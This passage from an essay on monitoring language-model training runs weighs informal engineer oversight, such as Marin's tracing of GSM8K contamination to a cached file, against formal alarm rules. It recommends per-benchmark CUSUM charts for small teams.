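Engineers also watch many signals at once and know what has changed recently. Marin's team traced its contamination by comparing two prompt styles, searching the data and recognising an old cached file. A formal rule could have detected the low GSM8K score but not its cause. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept the run going while mostly working on other Marin projects. An elaborate monitoring system would have taken time from a very small team.

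The best argument for monitoring informally is that nobody knows the fault rate or the power of the tests in advance. The runs described here range from no loss spikes to 40 rollbacks, and a precise optimum based on invented inputs can give false confidence. But uncertainty about the fault rate matters mainly for choosing the interval between evaluations, where a fourfold error adds only 25 per cent to the compute used by evaluations and lost to faults. It is a weaker reason to do without an alarm rule, since a team can set a threshold from the ordinary variation in its own scores.

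Such a rule would especially suit a small team. A run like SmolLM3's, with 290 evaluations of nine benchmarks, produces about 2,600 scores, too many for one person with other work to study carefully. A CUSUM chart for each benchmark takes a few lines of code and almost no compute. If the noise is independent and the baselines are well chosen, charts with a threshold of 5 would raise about three false alarms in total in a month of healthy training.
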